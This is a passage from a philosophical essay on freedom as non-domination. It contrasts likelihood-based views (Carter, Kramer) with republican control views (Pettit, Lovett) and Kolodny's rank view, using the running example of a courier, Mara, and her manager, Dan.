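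List and Valentini said that only "nearby" possible worlds matter, meaning those that differ little from our own. This doesn't help them. A world in which Mark's wife picks up the knife is improbable, but it is still nearby because it differs from ours by one decision.

Pettit has a reply that List and Valentini gave up. He counts a power to interfere as dominating only if its holder could use it with impunity, and Mark's wife would go to prison for using hers. Carter and Shnayderman accept that this answers the kitchen knife example, but they think Pettit still faces a larger problem. Some group might one day seize the state and use it without fear of punishment. No constitution can make that impossible, so if the mere possibility of unpunished interference makes people unfree, the citizens of even the best republic are unfree. Kramer similarly argues that officials could take away anyone's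 options if they all acted together, and that they refrain because they choose to. On a smaller scale, Mara's security in version 3 depends on the referee's willingness to do his job.

The likelihood view avoids these results. A coup is very unlikely in a stable country, so its possibility barely reduces anyone's freedom, and the same is true of Mark's nap. The view also explains why version 3 is better than version 2, since a man restrained only by habit is more likely to change his mind than a man watched by a referee. But if Dan had kept to his habit for twenty years and the referee was often asleep, the view would imply that Mara was freer under the habit, and Lovett would disagree.

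### Two figures for Mara

Even a simplified version of the measure shows how much Mara's chance of keeping her shifts depends on what she does, which the word "predictable" does not convey. Take one week in which she can either work the Sunday or refuse. In version 1, she keeps her shifts with probability 0.8 whichever she does. In version 2, the probability is 1 if she works and 0 if she refuses.

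Two figures summarise her position. One is her chance of keeping her shifts if she picks the safer option. The other is the sum of her chances of keeping them under each option, which gives a rough idea of how much she can do without losing them.

| Version | Keeps shifts if she works | Keeps shifts if she refuses | Best chance she can secure | Sum across both options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
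| 1. Random cuts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2. Habit of punishing refusals | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. The same policy as an enforced rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. The rule, until the couriers amend it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Kindness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When Mara moves from version 1 to version 2, the best chance she can secure rises from 0.8 to 1, but the sum falls from 1.6 to 1, so she is more secure but has less room to choose. The sum in version 1 would fall to 1 only if Dan cut her shifts in 50% of weeks.

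The gap widens over time. Over four weeks, Mara can accept or refuse her Sundays in sixteen different ways. In version 1, each has the same 41% chance of leaving her with all her shifts, so the sum across all sixteen is about 6.6. In version 2, she is certain to keep all her shifts if she works every Sunday and certain to lose some otherwise, so the sum is still 1. Compared with version 1, version 2 therefore rewards obedience more and leaves fewer alternatives as the period gets longer.

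Carter and Kramer's own measures are much more complicated than this simple sum. They would cover everything Mara could do with a free Sunday and everything she could buy with a week's pay, counting the combinations that other people prevent as well as those still open to her. A free Sunday with no money might still contain many options, which the sum leaves out because it includes only whether she keeps her shifts. The figures 1.6 and 1 therefore don't prove that Mara is freer overall in version 1, but they show that security and range of choice can move in opposite directions, and that a theorist who measures freedom by probability has to say how much each counts.

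Mara might prefer version 2. If she has rent to pay and no savings, she may care more about a certain income than about her Sundays. Her preference would not show that version 2 leaves her freer, because people often give up some freedom for something they need more. Her choices shrink in version 2 because Dan always punishes refusals, which also makes him easy to predict. But being able to predict him does not require this loss of choice. If he punished only one refusal in five and never cut her shifts otherwise, her best chance would be 1 and the sum would be 1.8, both better than in version 1.

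### The gentle giant

Version 5 scores highest of all. Republicans think the likelihood view goes wrong here, because nothing binds Dan except his own kindness. Kramer defends the result with a case that philosophers call the gentle giant. The giant is powerful enough to mistreat and exploit everyone around him but is firmly disinclined to do so. He is shy and reclusive and wants only to be left alone. He need not be physically strong, since he might have a family name or a talent that would bring him loyal followers if he wanted them.

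The chance that this man will seriously interfere with his neighbours is practically nil, and he doesn't make them adjust their behaviour to his wishes. Kramer concludes that the man's strength does not significantly reduce anyone's freedom. Republicans have to say that he has severely reduced his neighbours' freedom just by being able to dominate them, which Kramer thinks distorts the situation.

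The example is persuasive partly because the giant keeps to himself. Dan, by contrast, deals with Mara every week and controls most of her income. He might fall out with her, or the firm might replace him with someone worse. Carter and Shnayderman use possibilities like these to show that people who hold the likelihood view need not approve of kind masters. A person whose master is in a good mood is still more likely to suffer interference than a person with no master, so other things being equal she is less free. The 1s for version 5 in the table are based on the assumption, seldom true in real cases, that Dan's kindness is completely reliable.

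Carter and Shnayderman add that domination with almost no risk is highly unrealistic, and that if it did occur, nobody would have reason to call the dominated person's situation precarious or fearful. They also quote Kramer's advice that anyone who wants to make oppression unlikely should usually try to stop people from accumulating the power to oppress. Kramer can give this advice without thinking that unused power makes anyone unfree.

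Dan's kindness might also be selective. Suppose he is gentle with every courier except those who complain about him, and Mara, who has never complained, has never lost a shift. The likelihood view handles this case well, because it counts her as less free if she can't both complain and keep her shifts. But suppose Dan picks on couriers from one part of town, and Mara comes from another. Nothing she could do would lead him to cut her shifts, so on the likelihood view her freedom is intact, while that of a colleague from the targeted area is badly reduced. A republican would point out that Dan has the same power over both women and has chosen to use it on only one. The likelihood theorist can agree and still say that only the colleague has lost any options.

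Some people would object to Mara's position even if Dan never troubled her, because it places her beneath him. The philosopher Niko Kolodny treats "having no other individual as master" as an ideal, but Pettit (2026) notes in *Domination and Subordination* that Kolodny doesn't link this ideal closely with freedom.

Lovett takes the firmest position against the giant, since he denies that self-restraint by the powerful can reduce domination at all. Pettit allows an exception when an inner obstacle makes the powerful person unable to interfere. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, mention a similar case in a footnote, where someone's fear of confrontation is so debilitating that she would fail to interfere even if she cared enough for it to be rational. Her fear is an inner obstacle but not part of her will, so she couldn't interfere even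 if she decided to. The giant could, which is why republicans think his neighbours depend on his will.

The distinction between "would never" and "cannot" gets harder to apply as a disposition becomes firmer. Many decent people would say that they could not bring themselves to hit a child, and it isn't obvious whether they mean a choice or an incapacity. Pettit and Lovett have to find a point at which "would never" becomes "cannot", since they hold that a good deal of other people's freedom depends on which it is. For Kramer the distinction makes no difference to freedom, because a worker is equally likely to keep her shifts whether her employer would never cut them or could not.

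### Pettit's bounded probabilism

Pettit replied to Goodin and Jackson in 2008 with a position he called bounded probabilism, which gives probability a limited role in the theory of freedom.

A passage in Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*, which Ingham and Lovett quote, suggests where such limits might lie. He grants that interference is less likely when a dominating agent is benign, but says that "improbability of the kind in question here does not make for inaccessibility". This wording allows that another kind of improbability might make interference inaccessible. Interference can be unlikely because the powerful person doesn't want to interfere, or because he faces a constraint. The robustness requirement disregards the first reason. In a later book, which Moen quotes, Pettit applies the requirement to possible worlds "however unlikely some of those worlds may be".

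A bounded use of probability could then proceed in three steps, which are easiest to follow in Dan's case.

1. Find out why a cut is unlikely, separating Dan's wishes from the obstacles he would face.
2. Set his wishes aside and suppose that he did want to cut Mara's shifts, perhaps after a quarrel.
3. Ask how likely he would be to succeed and get away with it.

At the third step in version 5, the answer is that Dan would almost certainly succeed. Mara's unconditional forecast is zero, but only because of what Dan happens to want, so it doesn't count in her favour. If a referee prohibited such cuts and caught nine out of ten of them, Dan would usually fail or be penalised, and that probability would count. A republican can apply the same method to the threat of a coup. In a stable country, no group is likely to gain the power to rule without restraint. A republican can treat this as a reason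 for thinking citizens free while still refusing to count the good intentions of people who already have such power. Carter and Shnayderman recognise the difference between acquiring power and using it, but expect the two probabilities to rise and fall together in almost every real case.

The republican reason for leaving Dan's wishes out of the calculation is that Mara would still need his permission, however reliably he gave it, as in Pettit's doorkeeper example. If she treats his good nature as one more fact that makes a cut unlikely, she is dealing with him as Hayek's farmer deals with the river, even though Dan, unlike the river, can decide what he does.

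Goodin and Jackson could answer that this assumes what the argument was meant to prove. They think that dependence on another person's will is bad because it exposes people to a real risk, and only to the extent that it does. Pettit has further arguments about adaptation and ingratiation, but the distinction between wishes and obstacles doesn't by itself show why safe dependence should make anyone unfree.

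### Whether deterrence is only a matter of probability

Republicans also have to explain how laws protect people. Most laws penalize interference rather than make it impossible, so a person who doesn't mind the penalty can still interfere.

A gentle giant and a would-be robber who stays at home for fear of prison are both strong enough to attack their neighbours, but neither will, because on balance neither wants to. If the mere capacity to interfere makes the neighbours unfree, the law has not freed them from the robber, since he still has that capacity. If the law has freed them by making him unwilling to attack, it is hard to see why the giant's own unwillingness doesn't also free them from him. Republicans who rely on deterrence therefore seem to have to care about how likely interference is.

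Moen notes that, for Pettit, domination ends when interference becomes "inaccessible", meaning "not within the agent's power" rather than merely improbable. But Pettit and Skinner also explain that they want to stop people from interfering with impunity, so that anyone who interferes faces a heavy penalty. Moen cites the political theorist Keith Dowding's reply that people often get away with breaking the law, so nobody would ever be free if freedom required perfect law enforcement.

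Pettit asks for less than that. Under his eyeball test, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference, by the standards of their own society. Moen thinks this reasonable answer removes Pettit's disagreement with Carter and Kramer. People need reliable legal rights to pass the eyeball test, and such rights are also a good way to make interference unlikely and keep many combinations of options open. Moen argues that, in practice, the institutions Pettit wants are indistinguishable from those Carter and Kramer would want.

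Republicans could restore the difference by demanding protection that depends even less on what people prefer. Moen argues that stronger protection would involve more legal restrictions, which remove options, and would require citizens to spend a good deal of time watching their officials. In Mara's firm, the couriers might add a second referee to check the first, then have to give up some evenings to supervise both. At some point, a theorist who counts available options would stop adding protection, while a republican might continue.

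Moen's argument is about which institutions to build, and it doesn't settle the disagreement about what freedom is. Carter and Kramer can say that a reliably kind Dan barely reduces Mara's freedom, and they would recommend a referee only if the referee reduced the risk enough to justify the trouble. Pettit would want the referee however kind Dan was. Moen is probably right that the two sides will usually recommend the same laws, because legislators can't know in advance which employers will be kind and have to plan for all of them.

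The comparison between the robber and the giant leaves out one difference. The penalty deters people with many different motives, including greed, resentment and boredom, and fails only with someone who wants to attack so badly that he will accept prison. But the giant's good nature protects his neighbours only as long as he has it.

### Threats that people can ignore

Ingham and Lovett base their defence of republicanism on this difference. They want to explain how a penalty can protect people even though interference remains possible, without saying that freedom depends on how likely interference is. They start with a simple game.

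One person, A, can intervene in another person's choice. A values stopping the other person at *v* and loses *c* by intervening, so if he is rational, he intervenes when *v* is greater than *c*. *v* describes A's psychology, while *c* comes from his circumstances. Ingham and Lovett call each possible value of *v* a "type" of A.

Let A be Dan, and let the choice be Mara's decision to take a Sunday off. Without a referee, Dan can cut her shifts in a minute, which costs him perhaps $2 worth of effort. A rule against penalising refusals, backed by a fine, might raise the cost to $2,000. Suppose a kind Dan with no referee would care more than $2 worth in one week out of a hundred, and a harsher Dan who faced the fine would care more than $2,000 worth equally often. The likelihood view treats these two cases alike, because the chance that *v* exceeds *c* is 1% in both.

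Ingham and Lovett instead ask what kind of manager Dan would have to be to intervene, and whether people can justifiably ignore the possibility that he is that kind. With no referee, any mildly annoyed manager would intervene. With the fine, only a manager willing to pay $2,000 to spoil a courier's Sunday would, and people don't normally arrange their lives around managers like that.

Their exact test uses common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A set of types is ignorable when nothing of practical significance would change if it became common knowledge that the powerful person doesn't belong to it. In their example, one of two housemates could hold the other captive, but he would go to prison for years. If it became common knowledge that he isn't the type to accept prison for that, nobody would act differently,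 because everyone already behaves as if they knew it. A slave-owner only has to get up, cross a hot lawn and speak to his foreman to interfere with his slave. If it became common knowledge that he would never take that trouble, the slave could stop pleading with him and trying to please him. The slave therefore can't ignore the possibility that he would, and the owner dominates him.

Ingham and Lovett also apply the test to a wife under traditional family law, whose husband can legally stop her from taking a job. She is sure he never would. But employers don't know this, so they don't try to recruit her, and because she expects them not to, she has less reason to train for a career. If everyone knew what she knows, and knew the others knew it, she and the employers would behave differently. On this account, her husband still dominates her even though she puts the chance of his interfering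 at zero, because other people don't know what she knows and still respond to his power.

Mara is in a similar position in version 5. She may be certain that Dan will never cut her shifts, but a landlord may refuse to rent to her because he sees that her employer can halve her pay in any week. Now suppose everyone in town knew that Dan would never cut anyone's shifts, and knew that everyone else knew it. Publicly establishing that he was harmless would then change nothing, so the harsher types of Dan would be ignorable. By Ingham and Lovett's definition, he would no longer dominate Mara, although nothing outside his will restrained him. This result fits Kramer's view of the gentle giant better than it fits Lovett's denial that self-restraint can reduce domination. Lovett could reply that people never know one another's characters so well, but that would be a claim about how rarely such knowledge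 occurs.

Jafarov and Huseynli (2022), in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, argue that the test still depends on probability, even in the case of the wife. When Ingham and Lovett say that she faces no chance of interference, they consider only her husband, but when they explain why she is still unfree, they also consider the employers. If the employers' reluctance is part of what holds her back, the estimate should have included it, and the chance that someone will frustrate her wish to work is then high. A likelihood theorist can therefore agree that she is unfree and explain why without mentioning ignorable types.

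Ingham and Lovett wanted the example to show a loss of freedom without any probability of interference, and Jafarov and Huseynli are right that it doesn't. But their objection may not defeat the whole approach. The employers turn her away because the law gives her husband a veto, and a theory that traced their behavior to his power would explain more than one that only added up the chances of refusal.

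Jafarov and Huseynli's other objection is to the definition itself. They imagine a gentle husband whom the law allows to lock his wife indoors. She is terminally ill and so depressed that she no longer cares whether she can go out, and nobody else in their small society cares either. If it became common knowledge that her husband would never lock her in, nothing would change. The type of husband who would lock her in is therefore ignorable, and the test implies that her husband doesn't dominate her. Yet he could lock her in whenever he liked, so he does dominate her under Ingham and Lovett's own idea of domination as an insufficiently constrained ability to frustrate someone's choice.

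The case is extreme, but Mara could come close to it without being ill. After some years of version 2, she might have stopped wanting her Sundays free, and her friends might have stopped inviting her out. If everyone then learned that Dan no longer punished refusals, she might still work every Sunday. His power to punish her would have become ignorable because she had given up the choice it threatened.

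## The view that only control by the subject removes domination

On Philip Pettit's control view, domination ends only when the people subject to a power control it. Foreseeing how the power will be used doesn't end domination, and neither does learning to want what it allows or winning the goodwill of whoever holds it. Mara's life might be better if she could predict Dan's decisions, lost interest in her Sundays, or won his goodwill, but he would still decide her shifts.

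### How someone can control a choice by standing by

In 2008 Pettit set out a small table of cases in which one person, A, has to choose between x and y and prefers one of them. Another person, B, could block either option and is disposed to block one.

| | B is disposed to block x | B is disposed to block y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A prefers x | B blocks x, and A does y | B stands by, and A does x |
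| A prefers y | B stands by, and A does y | B blocks y, and A does x |

Pettit holds that B controls the choice in all four cases, although B interferes in only two. In the left-hand column A does y whatever she prefers, and in the right-hand column she does x whatever she prefers. B's disposition therefore determines what A does, and A's preference determines only whether B has to interfere. Someone who counted acts of interference would call A free in the other two cases, because she does what she wanted.

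Pettit calls what B does in the two quiet cases invigilation, after the person who watches over an exam and steps in only if a candidate cheats. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), an attack on Pettit's theory, mentions another of his images, a rider who has given a horse "its head". The rider lets the reins hang loose while the horse takes a road he is happy with, and can pull on them if it doesn't.

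The table assumes that A tries for the option she prefers. Suppose instead that she knows from an accurate conditional forecast which option B would block. If she prefers x and B would block it, she may do y straight away without trying x. B then doesn't have to interfere in any of the four cases because A censors herself, yet she does exactly what she did before.

If x is refusing a Sunday shift and y is working it, Version 2 of Mara's case belongs in the left-hand column. Dan punishes x by cutting Mara's shifts. She can still refuse, but the penalty is usually enough to make her work the Sunday. Once she has learned his habit, he never has to cut her shifts, and she covers his Sundays more reliably than when she was still finding out what he would do.

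Version 5 is harder for Pettit because Dan isn't disposed to block either option. This case would add a third column to the table, in which A does whichever of x and y she prefers. The table alone therefore can't show that a kind Dan controls what Mara does, and Pettit has to add that Dan decides which column they are in. In his 2024 chapter on republican freedom, Pettit contrasts standby control, like the doorkeeper's, with active control, which a person has if he hinders an option or would hinder it if someone chose it. Dan has active control in version 2, even in weeks when he does nothing, but only standby control in version 5.

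Jonah Goldwater, who defends freedom as non-interference, argues that the cases Pettit uses to show unfreedom without interference do involve interference. Version 2 supports him, since by Pettit's own definition Dan's standing penalty interferes with Mara's choice every week. Berlin could call Mara unfree for that reason alone. Pettit has to rely on version 5 for a case in which someone is unfree although nobody interferes.

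### Skinner on people who censor themselves

The historian Quentin Skinner gives self-censorship a larger part in the theory than Pettit does. In *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998) and later essays, he reconstructs what Roman writers and their English readers thought dependence did to people. In their view, people who know they live at someone else's mercy avoid saying or doing things that might displease him, even if he has made no threats. Skinner draws on Tacitus, who described how servile Rome's leading men became under the emperors.

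The self-censorship in version 2 is fairly narrow, because Mara knows what Dan punishes. She can tell him that his route planning is hopeless, as long as she turns up on Sunday. Skinner's dependants usually lack this knowledge, so they have to guess what might cause offence and keep well away from it. Even in version 5, Mara might laugh at Dan's jokes and put off reporting the faulty brakes on her bicycle, simply because she knows what he could do if he took against her. A better forecast would relieve some of this. If she could be sure that Dan didn't mind complaints, she would report the brakes, and to that extent Skinner's point favours predictability.

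Pettit agrees that dominated people often behave like this, but he doesn't think they must. In a paper he presented in September 2026, he says a person can find out that someone had power over her basic liberties for years. She was not fully free during those years, even though she didn't know about the power and never changed her behaviour. Pettit does require the dominator to know that he can interfere. If the scheduling software allowed Dan to cut shifts but nobody had told him, he would have the means to interfere but not, in Pettit's strict sense, the power, and he wouldn't dominate Mara until he found out.

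Kramer's complaint that Skinner makes unfreedom depend on what the victim knows therefore doesn't apply to Pettit. For Pettit, self-censorship is a common symptom of control and one way control takes effect, but control can exist without it. Skinner and Pettit also differ slightly in terminology. Skinner called his 2025 book *Liberty as Independence*, whereas Pettit prefers the older "independency" because "independence" suggests that a free person needs nobody.

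### The prisoner and the flatterer

Pettit's best-known argument against relying on adaptation appears in his 2011 article "The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference". It starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that a man is free if nothing stops him from doing "what he has a will to".

1. Suppose that a person is free in a choice as long as nothing stops him from taking the option he prefers.
2. A prisoner who wants to leave is not free, because the door is locked.
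3. If he came to prefer staying, nothing would stop him from taking the option he preferred.
4. He would then be free, by step 1, although the door was still locked.
5. But nobody can make himself free just by adapting his wishes to his constraints.
6. So step 1 is false, and freedom requires that the options a person doesn't want are open too.

Berlin had already made this objection, which is why he insisted that every door must be open. Pettit remarks that Berlin apparently didn't notice he was refuting a view Hobbes held. Pettit then turns the same reasoning against Berlin.

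1. Suppose that a person is free in a choice as long as nobody interferes with any of her options.
2. Someone who faces a doorkeeper disposed to shut one of the doors is not free.
3. If she flattered him until he decided to leave all the doors open, nobody would be interfering.
4. She would then be free, by step 1, although he could shut the doors as easily as before.
5. But nobody can make herself free, in words that Simpson quotes, "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet".
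6. So step 1 is false, and freedom requires that there is no doorkeeper with that discretion.

The first argument applies to version 2. Suppose that Mara comes to enjoy working Sundays because the roads are quiet and customers tip well. On Hobbes's account, she has become free, and Dan could free his whole workforce by persuading them that having weekends off matters little. Berlin and Pettit both deny that such a change of preference makes the couriers free, since a courier who refuses a Sunday still loses her shifts.

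The second argument applies to version 5 if Dan used to punish refusals and Mara won him over. She remembered his birthday, asked after his children and told him how well he ran the depot, and he has not cut her shifts since. On Berlin's account she has freed herself, but Pettit would say that she still has a master and has only made him kinder.

Although the two arguments have the same form, the second is less convincing. Adaptation changes only the prisoner's mind, so it is easy to agree that he can't free himself that way. Flattery changes how Dan will behave, and Mara really can take a Sunday off without losing a week's pay. Someone who thinks freedom consists of open doors could reject step 5 and say that Mara humiliated herself to gain something worth having. Berlin may have been closer to Pettit than his official theory suggests. Pettit points to a passage where Berlin says that a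 free person needs room in which he is "legally accountable to no one" for his movements, and even a doorkeeper who never intervenes would seem to take that away.

### What Carter and Kramer can and cannot absorb

Carter and Kramer don't need to reject step 5, at least for most real flatterers. As in the case of Ernest and his apple, they can say that a person who has to flatter was always free to act after flattering and never free to act without flattering. The same reply works for adaptation, since Mara has no new combinations open to her when she comes to like her Sundays. They therefore reach Pettit's verdict on version 2 without mentioning domination.

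Pettit answers that this misplaces the loss. He thinks it more natural to say that Dan's penalty reduces Mara's freedom in the choice itself, and not only her freedom overall. But both sides agree that the penalty reduces her freedom, and they disagree mainly about how to classify the loss.

Pettit gives a more substantial answer in his 2026 paper, where he separates two reasons a person might have for worrying about someone with power over her. The first is the chance that the power-holder will use that power, which changes with his mood. The second is that she is under his power at all, which remains true however small that chance becomes. Carter and Kramer's measure covers only the first.

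Suppose that Mara covers a shift for Dan on New Year's Eve. He is so grateful that he never again minds when she refuses to work a Sunday, and she doesn't have to do anything more to keep him grateful. Carter and Kramer can say that she could always have done the favour and then taken her Sundays off. But from January she has more combinations of actions open to her than a colleague who did Dan no favour, so by their measure she is now the freer of the two. Pettit would say that both women are as subject to Dan as they were in December.

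Carter and Kramer can accept their result without embarrassment. A traveller who pays a toll can use the road beyond it, and it isn't absurd to say that her payment opened the road. A republican could reply that when a slave buys his freedom, he also gets what he wants by giving his master something, but the master gives up the right to call him back. Dan has given up no power over Mara, since he could cut her shifts in January as easily as in December. The only change is that he no longer wants to.

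So the disagreement remains only where goodwill is secure and takes no effort to maintain. Most goodwill does take effort, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears from the ingratiation argument. If Mara has to remember Dan's birthday again next year, she lacks the option of forgetting it, and Carter and Kramer will count that against her freedom. In the cases that remain, the argument doesn't refute them, because only a reader who already thinks that Mara's subjection to Dan is a loss of freedom will see a reason to accept step 5.

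### Ulysses and his sailors

Pettit uses the story of Ulysses to show what would remove domination if forecasts, adaptation and favours are not enough. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto their rocks, so he told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. When he later struggled and shouted, they kept him tied. They interfered with him severely, but he had set the terms, so on Pettit's view they didn't dominate him.

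Ulysses meets two conditions. He influenced what the sailors did, and his influence gave their power a direction that he had set. In version 2, Mara has influence but does not set the direction. If the sailors had decided for themselves to tie Ulysses up, he might have predicted their behaviour just as well, and he could have influenced it by promising to stay away from the helm, but they would have been acting on their own terms.

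In Simpson's example, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. If she keeps it for a day as promised, she restricts his choice, but under his control. If she keeps it for a day because he has annoyed her, or because of her own views about what is good for him, she dominates him. He waits 24 hours in each case and could predict the wait equally well.

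This view lets republicans explain how a good law can interfere with people without making them unfree. Goldwater thinks they don't need it. He holds that regulations that seem to leave people free do interfere with them, but that the protection they give from greater interference outweighs this. On his account, a speed limit takes away a little freedom and saves more, and nobody has to show that drivers control it.

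Ulysses is also an awkward model for people who share a government or an employer, because he gave the order alone and to a crew under his command. Pettit can't offer every citizen that much control, since a citizen who had it would dominate the rest. He asks instead that each citizen have an equal share of influence.

An equal share can be very small. Suppose that Mara and forty other couriers vote on the Sunday rule in version 4, and that each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. About one time in eight, the forty will split evenly and Mara's vote will decide the matter. With forty million other voters, that would happen about one time in 8,000. Simpson, following the philosopher Assaf Sharon, doubts that somebody with so little influence over a collective decision controls it at all, and he can't see how it helps that everyone else has equally little.

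Pettit answers with what he calls the tough-luck test. Popular control is good enough if people can reasonably put an unwelcome decision down to bad luck rather than a hostile will. Mara might reasonably do so if she lost one close vote among colleagues who had listened to her. That would be harder if she lost every vote because the couriers without children outnumbered those with them.

Pettit also requires that people's influence not depend on the powerful actor's permission. If a government could cancel elections whenever it liked, it would dominate its citizens even if it obeyed every result, because they could vote only with its permission. If the firm in version 4 can abolish the couriers' vote next month, the vote gives them no control in Pettit's sense. The couriers need some way to resist, such as a strike. For citizens, Pettit relies on their readiness to protest, disobey and, as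 a last resort, revolt, which makes governments wary of provoking them.

Lovett and Pettit (2019) note in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that some republicans want the subjects themselves to exercise the control, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by people who make common cause with them, or by well-designed laws. The referee in version 3 may satisfy Lovett, but he won't satisfy Pettit, because Mara and the other couriers had no share in setting the terms the referee holds Dan to.

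### Simpson's three masters

Simpson argues that citizens' collective power to resist the state, which is supposed to complete their freedom, makes that freedom impossible. If citizens can together overpower a state, they can also overpower any one citizen. Nothing outside their own wills prevents them, so by Pettit's standards they dominate that person, however friendly they are.

Simpson's central example has three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two together are. In the first case, one master is ready to attack, but the other two are benevolent and refuse to join him. Simpson thinks each benevolent master plainly dominates the slave, since the attack could go ahead if either changed his mind. In the second case, all three are benevolent. Two masters would now have to change their minds, but the slave still depends on their goodwill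 and would still be wise to keep them happy. If that was a sign of domination in the first case, Simpson sees no reason to ignore it in the second.

He also describes a Dalit man in rural India drawing water from a well that the upper castes use. The man is strong, carries a knife and could fight off any single attacker, but an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him. Suppose that everyone in the village has come to reject the caste system and believe in the dignity of every person. The man now draws his water without fear. But the villagers' convictions are the same sort of internal check that Pettit dismisses in a kind master, so on Pettit's theory this change has not made the man free.

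A republican might reply that only a single agent, whether a person or an organised body such as a state, can dominate anyone. But then the people can't control the state, because they have that power only jointly, as in a revolution. Simpson compares them to holidaymakers who could form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. None of them could save her alone, but if someone on the beach asks whether they can save her, the right answer is yes, even before anyone has linked arms. So either unformed groups have such powers and our neighbours dominate us all, or they lack them and nothing stops the state from dominating us.

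Simpson concludes that people have to rely on one another's civic virtue, as many older republicans believed. But if the decency of neighbours can help to make someone free, it is hard to say why the decency of a master can't. Simpson acknowledges that someone with a kind master is unfree only if internal checks don't count.

### The reply that unformed groups are not all alike

Lovett and Pettit accept most of Simpson's reasoning. They agree that if every possible group had the powers he describes, domination would be inescapable, and that self-restraint wouldn't remove it. But they deny that every possible group has such powers.

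Lovett and Pettit imagine a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two of the people who live nearby would succeed if they attacked her together, but none could do it alone. Even if two of them want to, they can't act as a pair unless each knows that the other wants to and knows that the other knows it, and unless they have an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a reasonably healthy society it is risky even to raise the subject, because the other person will probably be horrified. So the two may live on the same street for years without having the ability to attack her. Lovett and Pettit call a group "capable" only if these conditions are already in place, so that its members could act together as soon as they wanted to.

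Some groups meet this standard, and Lovett and Pettit agree that those groups dominate people. For example, a black customer might walk into a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the other customers are white, and each knows that if anyone tells him to leave, the rest will help force him out. They dominate him even if they let him stay.

The same conditions explain how the people might control a government without dominating one another. In a democracy where citizens are neither intimidated nor apathetic, anyone who protests against a serious abuse of power can expect others to back her, and everyone knows it. That makes the citizens capable of resisting the government, but not of ganging up on a randomly chosen neighbour, because nobody expects support for that.

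Pettit restated the point in 2026 by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. An existing agent who can interfere with someone already dominates her. The possibility that such an agent will come into being should worry her only to the extent that it is likely. Dan in version 5 illustrates the first kind, and the jogger's neighbours illustrate the second.

This is a good answer to the claim that republican freedom is impossible, but it has the odd consequence that the jogger's freedom depends partly on her neighbours' ignorance of one another. If the two men learned from a rumour about each other's wishes and where to meet, they would begin to dominate her that evening, although their wishes, their strength and the law had stayed the same. Kolodny, whose own theory is about rank, doubts that such ignorance is the sort of external constraint republicans have in mind, and expects that people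 would often discover their joint strength. Pettit replies that this would show only that domination was likely to arise, not that it already existed.

The slave with three masters remains a difficulty. Lovett and Pettit say that the masters don't dominate him if they haven't yet reached the necessary understanding. But they admit that three people could easily reach one, and that he might therefore have good reason to fear each of them and defer to them. They attribute this to the likelihood that the masters will acquire a power they don't yet have. So the slave can remain undominated by keeping all three in a good mood, which ensures that none of them ever raises the subject with the others. A republican can insist that he is preventing domination rather than escaping it, but the result is still uncomfortable for a theory that began by denying that people could make themselves free by pleasing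 the powerful.

Not everybody is in the position of a randomly chosen neighbour. The couriers in version 4 can resist the firm only if each of them knows that the others will stop work too, so they need a plan, a way to spread the word and some means of discouraging anyone who carries on working. If Mara can't afford to lose a week's pay and wants to work through the strike, she is the person they would try to discourage. Her colleagues know that they will all stop speaking to her and refuse to swap shifts with her, so they are a capable team by Lovett and Pettit's own conditions. To be protected from them, she would need a rule that they couldn't change whenever they were angry with her, and a referee to enforce it.

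## The view that the wrong lies in being ranked below another

During a strike, Mara's colleagues could make her life harder than a kind Dan ever would. But they would still be her equals, and once the strike was over none of them could tell her which parcels to deliver. On the rank view this difference matters most, because the wrong in domination is standing below another person. *The Pecking Order* (Kolodny 2023) defends this view. It argues that freedom and fair distribution cannot by themselves explain many familiar political ideas, including objections to corruption and paternalism, but that a concern to avoid inferiority can.

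### What remains to complain about

Kolodny argues by elimination. As Wilson (2024) explains in his review of *The Pecking Order*, the book recognises two other broad kinds of claim that people have on one another. They can ask others to improve their situation, for instance by providing safety or material goods, and not to invade their bodies or perhaps their property. If someone still has a complaint when others have met both kinds of claim, the complaint must have another source.

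A slave might have everything he needs and a master who is certain never to interfere with him. Nobody would be invading his body, and his choices would not be at risk. On this view, if he still has a complaint, it is that another person ranks above him.

In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, a paper he wrote while working on the book, Kolodny applies the method to employment. In one case, a boss has good enough business reasons either to dismiss an employee or to keep him, so simply dismissing him would not wrong him. Yet the boss does wrong him by saying that he will be fired unless he washes the boss's car, even though this gives him a way to keep the job. In another case, two equally deserving workers want overtime. Neither could complain of favouritism if the boss gave them none, but if he gives one of them two hours, the other can complain, although she is no worse off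 than if neither had got any. Kolodny thinks both bosses use their superior position in ways that the reasons for having a boss do not support.

Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, objects that the car-wash demand is an ordinary threat, which Pettit's account of interference already covers. Before the boss made the demand, the employee could keep his job without washing the car, and afterwards he couldn't. Icardi compares the employee's options with those he had before, while Kolodny compares them with what the boss owed him. The overtime case is harder to explain as interference, because the second worker gets nothing whether or not the boss favours the first.

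In a later example that bears on the likelihood view, Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, imagines a state that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people. The two punishments deter equally well, so black people are no less safe, but the law still ranks them lower. Carter and Kramer could reply that they are measuring freedom, and that a law can be insulting to people without making them less free. That seems right, but it means that people can have a serious complaint even when they face no greater risk than others.

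Kolodny thinks the mere possibility of interference explains the complaint no better. Icardi describes two charges that Kolodny makes against republicans. The first is that they are "possibilist", because they count a person as dominated if someone could interfere with her, even if he certainly won't. The second is that they let any will dominate, including a group's. Kolodny thinks these commitments together make domination inescapable, as Simpson had argued with his three masters. If everyone is always at the mercy of some possible group, that fact can't explain what is special about having a master. Inferiority is easier to escape, because it requires an actual relationship in which one individual ranks above another.

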